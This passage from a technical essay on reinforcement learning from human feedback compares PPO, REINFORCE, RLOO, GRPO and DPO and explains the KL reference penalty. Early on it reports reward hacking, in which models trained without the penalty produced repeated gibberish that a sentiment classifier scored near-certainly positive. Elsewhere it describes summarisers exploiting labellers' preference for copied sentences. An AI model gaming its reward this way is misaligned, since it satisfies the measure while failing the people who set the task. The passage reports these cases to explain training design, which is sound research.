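Each adjustment therefore changes β by at most 2%, and doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The limit of 0.2 applies to the relative error in the KL divergence and is unrelated to PPO's ε. The rule differs from the adaptive penalty in the PPO paper, which penalises divergence from the old policy.

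Ziegler and colleagues tested training without the penalty, using a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews in place of the human labellers. The reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. In the published samples, the policy continued three unrelated excerpts with the same text, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The mean score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability, under the classifier, that the text was positive.

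An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, did not help. The samples became more varied but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly", and scored about as high. The reason becomes clear when we split the average penalty in two:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × (entropy of π) + β × (average of log π_ref).

The entropy bonus supplies only the first term, which is just as high for random nonsense as for varied prose. The second term is higher for text that is probable under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gave each of the 24 gibberish tokens a probability of one in 10,000, and the policy gave each a probability of 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 22 points, far more than the reward of 8.

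PPO trained the policies that produced these samples, so they are direct evidence that clipping does not keep a model near its starting point. However, the policies were trained on an artificial reward, and no human labeller would have scored such text highly. With real labellers and the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description.

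Despite the penalty, the summarisation model trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news. Copying made the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences because this was quick. Copied sentences are fluent, so a penalty for unlikely text gives little protection when labellers favour them too much.

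In a more extreme case, a programming error trained a model to write fluent text of the kind labellers rated lowest. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

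### The same penalty without PPO

Nothing in the penalised reward refers to the old policy, a clip range or repeated passes over a batch, so the basic policy gradient can use it too. The one complication is that R contains π and therefore depends on θ, whereas the derivation of the policy gradient assumed that the reward did not. Differentiating the average penalised reward gives

∇E[R] = E[ R ∇ log π ] − β E[ ∇ log π ].

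The last term is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The basic policy gradient can therefore treat R as an ordinary reward and still give an unbiased gradient estimate. It has a slight advantage over PPO here, because it takes only one step per batch and so never uses an out-of-date penalty.

The two techniques also have separate histories. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL constraint from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it with a form of Q-learning, a family of methods that learn the value of each action. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) similarly used a reference penalty with Q-learning in RLHF.

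Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with a descendant of REINFORCE, which draws five answers to each problem and uses the average reward of the other four as the baseline for each answer. Training was stable with the penalty in the reward, as in the formula above. They did not compare this method with PPO, so the result does not show which optimiser is better. But it means that a fair comparison has to give both optimisers the penalty, because if only PPO had it, the experiment would partly measure the effect of the penalty.

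How a program applies the penalty turned out to matter. Some methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), put it in the objective that the program differentiates instead of in the reward. GRPO is a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. Shah and colleagues tested both placements with two estimates of the KL divergence, the plain log ratio and the less noisy u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref/π.

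| Estimate | Placement | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| Log ratio | Objective | Biased, zero on average | Unstable |
| u − 1 − log u | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| u − 1 − log u | Objective | Biased | Stable |

All four use a correct estimate of the divergence, but only one gives the correct gradient on average. The second row shows an easy programming mistake. Differentiating the log ratio directly leaves only the term that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. The version with the unbiased gradient also produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

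### Keeping or dropping the reference penalty

Most implementations of RLHF with a learned reward model still include the penalty, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book. It is not always sufficient. InstructGPT's developers added a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered its scores on public language benchmarks.

The dispute is mainly about tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. These tasks have no reward model to exploit, and a model learning to reason at length may benefit from moving far from its starting point. Lambert also reviews evidence that training on a model's own answers limits forgetting even without an explicit penalty. Several research groups have therefore dropped the penalty.

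Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, kept the KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001. This is hundreds of times smaller than the values used in 2019, although differences in reward scale and implementation make a direct comparison unreliable. Without a penalty or another countermeasure, the model's entropy fell sharply early in training, which left too little variety in its outputs for it to learn from. Even this small penalty reduced the problem, as did a higher upper clip bound. Liu and colleagues suggest that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models without supervised fine-tuning, whereas their model could already reason coherently.

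*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by theoretical analysis. When the starting model is capable, a reference penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy. When the starting model is weak, the penalty can hinder learning. Shah and colleagues add a practical reason for keeping the penalty, which is that it can stabilise asynchronous training, where the answers come from a policy that lags well behind the current one.

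A fixed reference model can hinder a long training run. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty for diverging from it came to dominate the objective, and the policy almost stopped changing. At other times the divergence rose suddenly, although clipping was active throughout. They occasionally replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, after which training recovered. They also restarted the optimiser at the same time, so the new reference model may not fully explain the recovery. After a replacement, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model. The reference model is then updated during training, as the old policy is, but much less often.

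## Why PPO became the standard optimiser in early RLHF

The reference penalty works with any policy gradient method, so early RLHF systems could have combined it with REINFORCE. Most of the influential projects used PPO instead. Their papers give few reasons for the choice, and none compares PPO with a well-tuned basic policy gradient.

### REINFORCE for text before RLHF

Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train text generators for several years before OpenAI trained language models on human preferences. The reward usually came from a formula such as BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) applied REINFORCE to text generation by treating each word as an action and giving one reward at the end of the sentence.

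Plain REINFORCE had a poor reputation in this work. According to the survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), it could converge slowly or fail because the vocabulary was large and the policy might start from random parameters. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a random policy would write any particular ten-word sentence about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so it would hardly ever produce a sentence worth rewarding.

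The 2015 paper's remedy was MIXER, which combines supervised learning with REINFORCE. The model first learns from human-written examples. REINFORCE then trains only the last few words of each sentence, adding more at each stage, while supervised learning continues on the rest. In a 20-word sentence, REINFORCE might train the last two words, then the last four, and eventually all 20.

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule for these stages and to settings such as the learning rate. MIXER also gave every word the same reward as the whole sentence. The captioning researchers instead estimated a separate value for each word by completing each partial caption several times and averaging the scores, and training then converged faster and was more stable. Other researchers used a critic to predict the final score after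 each word, an approach that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. Self-critical sequence training used a baseline that was easier to compute, the score of the sentence that the model writes when it always picks the most probable word. The summarisation survey reports that this method had low variance.

Earlier problems with REINFORCE in text generation gave developers a reason to distrust it, but those problems apply only partly to RLHF. RLHF avoids the problem of starting from random parameters because its initial model already writes fluently. The vocabulary is still large, at about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, but a trained model gives most tokens almost no probability in any one context. The remedies that worked in the earlier cases were a better starting point, a better baseline and separate credit for each word. None of them limited the size of an update, as PPO's clipping tries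 to do.

### From A2C to PPO

The best-known early experiments in RLHF with deep networks did not use PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) appeared a month before the PPO paper. It used TRPO to train simulated robots and A2C, a form of the basic policy gradient, to train Atari players, in both cases from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

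"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons while the policy trained, so the reward for the same behaviour could change. The paper chose policy gradient methods because they were expected to tolerate this and had worked on similar problems. It took its settings from ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, because a changing reward calls for more exploration. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training with learned rewards tended to be less stable and more variable.

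Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues switched to PPO for their experiments with GPT-2, without giving a reason. They used the PPO2 version from OpenAI's published code, mostly at its default settings. In a simulated task with a known reward, they calculated the best possible policy at each distance from the reference model and compared PPO's results with it. This was a demanding test, but it did not compare PPO with another optimiser.

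*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used PPO to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers made four passes over each batch and gave the reference penalty a weight of 0.05. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The paper does not explain why the researchers chose PPO.

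Their alternative to reinforcement learning was best-of-N sampling, in which a supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. This needs no further training, but its KL divergence from the supervised model grows slowly, as

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Best-of-N has a divergence of 3.2 with 64 summaries per post and 5.2 with 512. The final 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy had a divergence of 14, which best-of-N would reach only with about three million summaries per post. A larger divergence is not necessarily better, and Stiennon and colleagues found that people liked the summaries less when a policy optimised the reward model too strongly. But best-of-N was poorly suited to making large changes. REINFORCE, which also updates the model's parameters, could in principle have moved the model as far as PPO did.

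### InstructGPT and PPO-ptx

InstructGPT applied the same approach to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduce PPO with the words "Once again following Stiennon et al." and give no further reason for using it. They trained on 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512, each split into eight minibatches of 64. They made one pass over each batch, for a total of 4,000 gradient steps. The clip range was 0.2, and the reference penalty had a weight of 0.02.

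In their paper, the name InstructGPT refers to models trained with a variant called PPO-ptx, which adds a term for predicting pretraining text to counter the drop in scores on public language tests. PPO-ptx maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + w E_pretrain[ log π(x) ],

where the last average is over ordinary pretraining text and w was 27.8. For each minibatch, the program added a gradient that made this text more probable to the gradient from PPO. It used eight times as many pretraining examples as answers. The additional term greatly reduced the losses on the public tests without much effect on labellers' preferences. It contains no probability ratio and no clip, so it would work equally well with REINFORCE.

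Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also compared their models with GPT-3 given a carefully written prompt, with their own supervised models, and with versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks. These comparisons show that the reinforcement learning stage improved the model, but not how much of the improvement depended on PPO. The paper calls the supervised models "SFT" and the models from the reinforcement learning stage "PPO", so readers can easily credit the optimiser with the benefit of the whole stage.

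### Anthropic and Meta

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers also followed the 2020 summarisation project, but they gave a reason for using PPO, "to stabilize RL training". They used a clip range of 0.2 and made one, two or four passes over each batch, depending on the experiment.

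Their reference penalty had a weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. In their reward model, a difference of 0.1 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer only about 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. Because it did little to restrain the policy, their project is a more interesting case for PPO than InstructGPT.

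Even so, some PPO runs became unstable and the researchers ended them early. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the smaller ones were generally harder to stabilise. The researchers suspected that the reward model was the cause, because they had trained it almost entirely on answers from 52-billion-parameter models and then used it to score unfamiliar text from the small ones. Clipping cannot correct errors in the reward, because it only limits how quickly the policy changes in response to it.

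*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning for the early versions of its chat model. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the model learns to reproduce it by supervised learning. From about the fourth version onwards, Meta followed this with PPO, again using the scheme of Stiennon and colleagues. It made one pass over each batch of 512 answers, in minibatches of 64, with a clip range of 0.2.

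The third version of Llama 2's chat model, trained before Meta introduced PPO, already beat ChatGPT in Meta's tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta scored those tests with its own reward models, which it warned might favour Llama 2. Still, the result suggests that a simpler method could improve a chat model substantially. Of these projects, Meta's also came closest to comparing optimisers, but it used its two methods in sequence, and neither was a basic policy gradient.

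| Project | Optimiser | Passes per batch | Weight of reference penalty | Reason or precedent given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and Atari, 2017 | TRPO and A2C | 1 | No penalty | Policy gradients suit a changing reward |
| GPT-2 continuations and summaries, 2019 | PPO | 4 | 0.03, 0.1 or adaptive | None |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | PPO | 4 | 0.05 | None |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | PPO | 1 | 0.02 | The 2020 project |
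| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | PPO | 1, 2 or 4 | 0.001 | Stability |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | 1 | 0.005 or 0.01 | The 2020 project |

### Did PPO suit the problem better?

Later accounts usually explain PPO's popularity by its technical qualities, but their explanations fit the whole RLHF recipe better than they fit PPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) attributes PPO's dominance to its ability to use learned rewards while controlling how far the policy drifts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits constraints that stop the model from straying destructively from what it learned in pretraining. But REINFORCE can use the same learned reward, and the reference penalty, rather than PPO, limits the total drift.

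Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, argues more precisely that PPO is more stable than off-policy value-based methods, which learn the value of actions from data that other policies may have collected. He attributes this stability to PPO's nearly on-policy data and its conservative updates. REINFORCE's data are fully on-policy, so of these two properties, only the conservative updates could make PPO more stable than REINFORCE.

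A better argument for PPO is the cost of samples. Large language models generate text slowly, and Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (days of running one GPU) to train their larger model with reinforcement learning. An optimiser that gets more training out of each answer could save a lot of money, and the projects of 2019 and 2020 reused their answers by making four passes over each batch.

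InstructGPT and Llama 2, however, used each answer for only one gradient step. REINFORCE could have taken the same number of steps with the same number of answers by sampling 64 at a time. PPO was still useful because generating 512 answers together usually makes better use of the hardware, and the probability ratio corrects for the policy's changes over the next eight steps. But this benefit was much smaller than in the robot experiments, where PPO took 320 steps on each batch.

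Noisy and changing rewards aren't a reason to choose PPO in particular either. Christiano and colleagues gave changing rewards as a reason to use policy gradients in general, and chose A2C for half of their experiments. In the later standard recipe, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so that reason mostly no longer applies.

The fear that training would collapse was reasonable, because a bad update can damage a model that took months to pretrain. PPO was designed to make such updates less likely. Anthropic's researchers, who said they chose PPO for its stability, also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They took this as a sign that most of the training changed the policy only slightly. If so, collapse may have been less of a danger than in robot control, where a policy is trained from scratch.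 But all their runs used PPO, so they cannot show what would have happened without clipping.

PPO also trains a critic. When the critic and the policy share one network, as they did in Ziegler and colleagues' work, early updates to the critic can partly destroy the pretrained policy. Stiennon and colleagues therefore used separate networks. REINFORCE with a simple average as its baseline avoids this problem because it has no critic.

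### Convenience, people and imitation

PPO was simpler than TRPO, the obvious alternative for limiting the size of updates. TRPO's extra calculations would probably have been awkward for a model spread across many GPUs. Schulman and colleagues had also claimed that PPO, unlike TRPO, was compatible with dropout and with a network shared by the policy and value function, but these advantages hardly mattered in RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off, and Stiennon and colleagues stopped sharing the network. Simplicity also cannot explain why developers preferred PPO to REINFORCE, which is simpler than both PPO and TRPO.

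PPO's availability probably mattered more. By 2019 it had performed well on robots and games, including in comparisons with A2C, and OpenAI's researchers already had a working version in their company's code. Christiano and colleagues had likewise used established methods and settings in 2017. In both cases the researchers were mainly studying human feedback, and a familiar optimiser meant one less possible source of problems.

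Researchers also carried the method from one project to the next. Six of the eight authors of the 2019 paper were among the nine authors of the 2020 paper, and four of those nine worked on InstructGPT. Paul Christiano was an author of all three, and of the 2017 paper. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, joined them for InstructGPT. Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, co-founded Anthropic, where the next major RLHF project also used PPO.

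InstructGPT, Anthropic and Meta all explicitly followed the 2020 summarisation project in using PPO, although the 2025 survey credits InstructGPT with popularising it. Anthropic was probably not imitating InstructGPT, because its paper came out so soon afterwards. InstructGPT more plausibly influenced the many smaller projects that began after ChatGPT.

By 2023 those projects could download PPO programs written for language models. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), for example, used the public library trlX with batches of 512 answers and a clip range of 0.2. InstructGPT and Llama 2 used the same two values. A clip range of 0.2 had given the best average score on seven simulated robot tasks in 2017. It may also work well for language models, but later projects seem more likely to have copied it than to have each found it independently.

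The papers support familiarity and imitation as explanations for PPO's adoption more strongly than any demonstrated technical advantage, so its adoption is not evidence that it was better than a basic policy gradient. The laboratories may have made comparisons they never published. Their successes show that PPO was good enough, but REINFORCE might have been good enough too with the same starting model, reward model and reference penalty.

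### Four models in memory

Standard PPO for RLHF involves four language models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Training changes the policy and the critic, while the other two stay fixed. Storing the probabilities that the old policy gave to the sampled tokens removes the need for a fifth model.

Suppose each of the four has seven billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a fixed model occupies 14 gigabytes. A model in training needs far more space, since the computer must also hold its gradients and Adam's running averages. A common arrangement takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes per model. The total is then

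112 + 112 + 14 + 14 = 252 gigabytes,

before counting the memory needed to process any text. Clipping adds almost nothing to this. REINFORCE without a critic would need 140 gigabytes, because it would still use the reward model and the reference model. The avoidable cost of PPO is therefore mostly the cost of its critic.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the burden by using a reward model and a critic of six billion parameters each, even for their policy of 175 billion. The four models then had 362 billion parameters in total, compared with 700 billion for four full-sized models. They did this partly to save computation and partly because reward models of 175 billion parameters were less stable to train, which made them poor starting points for a critic.

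Smaller research groups had to reduce memory use further. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) used software that required every model to be on every GPU, so it stored the weights at eight-bit precision and trained only small additional matrices (LoRA). With two GPUs, 200 training steps took about 16 hours. The settings that mattered most for stable convergence were the weight of the reference penalty and the batch size, both of which are also settings in REINFORCE.

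Large laboratories had different engineering problems. Meta divided its 70-billion-parameter model among many GPUs, which worked well for gradient steps but initially made text generation about 20 times slower. Its engineers recovered most of the lost speed by gathering the weights on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterwards. An iteration of PPO then took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations lasted 18 to 37 hours. Any method that samples from the current policy would have the same problem with slow generation.

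### Reproducing PPO for language models

PPO for language models also had the sensitivity to implementation details that Engstrom and colleagues had found with robots. For example, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that existing programs rescaled the advantages separately within each minibatch, which made training unstable when the minibatches were small. With only a few answers, the average and spread used for rescaling depend heavily on which answers are in the group. Rescaling across the whole batch solved the problem.

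*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) focused on making PPO work reliably. According to the technical survey of 2025, the paper attributed PPO's success to constraints on the policy, such as clipping or KL penalties, and introduced a variant, PPO-max, to make training more stable. The need for this variant suggests that ordinary PPO was not stable enough to use without special care.

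Published papers did not always contain enough information to repeat the work. Stiennon and colleagues released their preference data and code for running their smaller models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced their project and recorded more than twenty implementation details. For example, the original training used a million episodes, but the dataset had only 116,722 training examples, so the later researchers had to guess that the program had reshuffled and reused the prompts, going through them about eight and a half times.

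The reproduction also clipped changes in the critic's predictions, with the same threshold of 0.2 as for the policy, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that this hurt performance on simulated robots.

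## Whether RLHF needed PPO

PPO makes two main changes to the basic policy gradient. It clips probability ratios so that it can take several steps on one batch, and in its usual form it computes advantages from a critic's predictions. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF needs neither change. They also trained PPO and several forms of REINFORCE from the same starting models with the same reward models, a comparison that the early projects had left out.

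### The argument against clipping and the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues expect very large, noisy updates to be rare in RLHF because it starts from a model that already writes well.

A trained model also has few realistic choices at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this in a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the most probable next token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had over 90%. Whole answers can still vary a great deal, because even an answer made of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has a probability of less than one in 100 billion. The results make low-noise gradients plausible, but they don't measure the noise.

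If updates are small, the policy stays close to the one that generated the answers, and clipping has little effect. For every combination of model and dataset, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference to the reward. The researchers then also removed the probability ratio and set λ to 1, which turns PPO into the basic policy gradient, and the reward rose slightly, if anything.

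These runs took only two gradient steps per batch. Clipping cannot act on the first step, so an average clipping rate just under 5% could mean a rate of nearly 10% on the second. The experiment is good evidence that clipping is unnecessary under these conditions, but it doesn't show whether clipping is needed when a program reuses each batch many times.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF does not need a critic. The reward model scores only complete answers, and adding a given token to a text always produces the same result, so they treat the whole answer as one action. REINFORCE then does not need the value estimates for partial answers that PPO gets from its critic.

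They tested the critic's contribution by varying λ. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, while lower values reduce noise but let the critic's errors bias the advantage estimates. On a dialogue task with a Llama model, λ = 1 gave the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as λ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. In this setting, the added bias hurt more than the reduction in noise helped.

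### A baseline from other answers

Without a critic, REINFORCE still needs a baseline. The simplest one that Ahmadian and colleagues tried is the average of all rewards so far in training. It is the same for every prompt, so whether an answer looks good may depend only on how easy the prompt is.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, solves this problem by sampling k answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other k − 1:

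Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1).

Suppose four answers to one prompt earn rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 2, after subtracting the reference penalty.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.33 | +2.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 |

The update makes the first answer more probable and the last two less probable. The second answer has no effect because its reward equals the average reward of the others.

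Each baseline leaves out the answer's own reward because a baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated. If the average included all four rewards, it would be 3 for every answer, and the first advantage would be 2 instead of 2.67. All four advantages, and therefore the gradient, would shrink by a quarter, which is like lowering the learning rate by a quarter.

RLOO needs no memory for a critic, but it has to generate several answers per prompt. Unlike rejection sampling, it also learns from the worse answers.

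### The comparison of 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues used two datasets. TL;DR consists of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summarisation, and HH is Anthropic's collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from two models, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and Llama with seven billion.

They also included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the reference model.

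GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts against reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and, for one of the three settings, the average length of its answers.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per answer (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Basic policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
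| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| Rejection sampling, best of four | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

In this table, the basic policy gradient is the per-step version with a learned baseline, so it still trains a critic. REINFORCE with a moving average has no critic and did at least as well, which supports the view that estimates for partial answers are unnecessary.

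PPO came last in both dialogue settings and second to last on TL;DR. RLOO with four answers per prompt beat it by 10.3 percentage points on TL;DR and by 14.5 and 32.1 points in the dialogue settings. The extra answers gave RLOO an advantage, so PPO's losses to the two simpler methods are a fairer test of whether its added complexity helps.

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about two points. The basic policy gradient's lead of 2.8 points on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence, but its lead of 20.3 points with Llama is far too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Different random seeds might add further variation. On HH with Pythia, RLOO did worse with four answers than with two, although the larger group should give a better baseline.

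### Short answers and few settings

The clearest sign that something went wrong with PPO is that its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words, which is seldom enough for a helpful reply. In the Llama setting, the win rate rises with length for every method in the table up to about 60 tokens. GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers just because they were longer, or the short ones may have been worse. Either way, a team that wanted a good PPO assistant would probably have noticed the problem and adjusted the settings.

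Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and the basic policy gradient, and three for RLOO and rejection sampling. They chose 0.000001 for every method, so the extra rate gave RLOO no advantage. But this was the lowest rate they tried, and a lower one might have helped PPO.

In their own experiments, removing the clip made almost no difference, so clipping can hardly explain a gap of 20 points between PPO and the basic policy gradient. The remaining difference is the critic's role in estimating advantages, and setting λ to 1 changes that within PPO. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against relying on an inaccurate critic than against PPO itself.

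Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgments against human preferences, or study what happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Their models were also much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Larger models are stronger before RLHF begins, which might make PPO even less necessary, but a failed training run would also cost more.

### What tuned PPO can do

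In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) judged PPO much more favourably. They noticed that DPO often led academic benchmarks, although the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO, and suspected that academic versions of PPO were poorly tuned. The changes that mattered most in their experiments were rescaling the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy.

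With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to programming. On a set of competition problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. Each system could submit ten of the 1,000 programs it generated for each problem.

This conflicts with Ahmadian and colleagues' results on HH, where DPO beat PPO by about 10 points with Pythia and 30 with Llama. The tasks and models differed, but the conflict adds to the suspicion that PPO performed far below its best in their comparison.

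Xu and colleagues also identified a weakness in DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a labeller preferred the first answer to the second. DPO's loss is then

log( 1 + (b/a)^β ),

where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second answers. The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that writes the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody has ever judged the third answer.

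PPO avoids this outcome because it samples answers from the policy and penalises them for departing from the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would incur an infinite penalty. The example is extreme, since real language models give almost every answer some probability. But Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in a small simulation.

However, REINFORCE has the same protection, since it also samples from the policy and can use the same penalty. Xu and colleagues mention that other actor-critic methods could optimise the same objective, but they chose PPO because earlier projects had. Their results strongly support training on the policy's own answers and tuning PPO properly, but do not conflict with Ahmadian and colleagues' main claim that a simpler method could do the same job.

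### GRPO keeps the clip and drops the critic

GRPO, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clip but compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The advantage of each answer is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the answer receives the same advantage.

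For the rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 2, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so GRPO's advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If the rewards were 3.10, 3.00, 2.95 and 2.95, the differences between them would be twenty times smaller, but so would the standard deviation, and GRPO would give the same advantages. RLOO's advantages would be twenty times smaller.

When answers are either right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1 if half are correct. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

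A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division. Its advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by the constant (k − 1)/k, which a change in the learning rate can cancel. If the program also takes only one step on each full batch and applies the reference penalty in the same way, the two methods are equivalent. GRPO's success is therefore further evidence that language models can learn well without a critic, but whether its clipping matters depends on how often the program reuses the data.

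### One gradient step or many

With only one gradient step per full batch, PPO reduces to the basic policy gradient and never clips. In his chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert concludes that the reference penalty is then the main restraint on the policy. He reports that developers often use a single step for language models, in which case PPO and REINFORCE differ mainly in how they estimate advantages.

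Other developers take more steps. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used four PPO update iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. The developers thus kept the largest model's training stable by giving up the reuse of answers that clipping is meant to make safe. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for reasoning models, takes 16 gradient steps per batch. Taking many steps doesn't necessarily mean reusing answers, since the program can split a batch into 16 minibatches and use each once. But by the last step, the policy has been updated 15 times since it generated the answers.

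Clipping has more effect when each sample is reused for more updates. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues rewarded a language model for short answers and varied the number of updates on each sample. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one. A method that imitates the best of several sampled answers, with no correction for old data, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

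Tajwar and colleagues report that PPO tolerated reusing samples better than REINFORCE did, and they attribute PPO's tolerance to the clip. Their detailed experiment on reuse did not include REINFORCE, though, so it supports the comparison only indirectly. They regard their conclusions as mostly compatible with those of Ahmadian and colleagues.

Clipping does not always keep training stable when each batch is reused many times. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, without a reference penalty and with between one and 16 passes over each batch. GRPO, which used clipping throughout, became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations.

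They replaced the clip with the quadratic penalty that Xie and colleagues had proposed for robots, which pulls probability ratios back towards the old policy. Training then remained stable for longer, progressing more slowly at first but reaching similar accuracy in the end. Because they still restrained the updates, their results do not show how many passes training would have remained stable for without any restraint.

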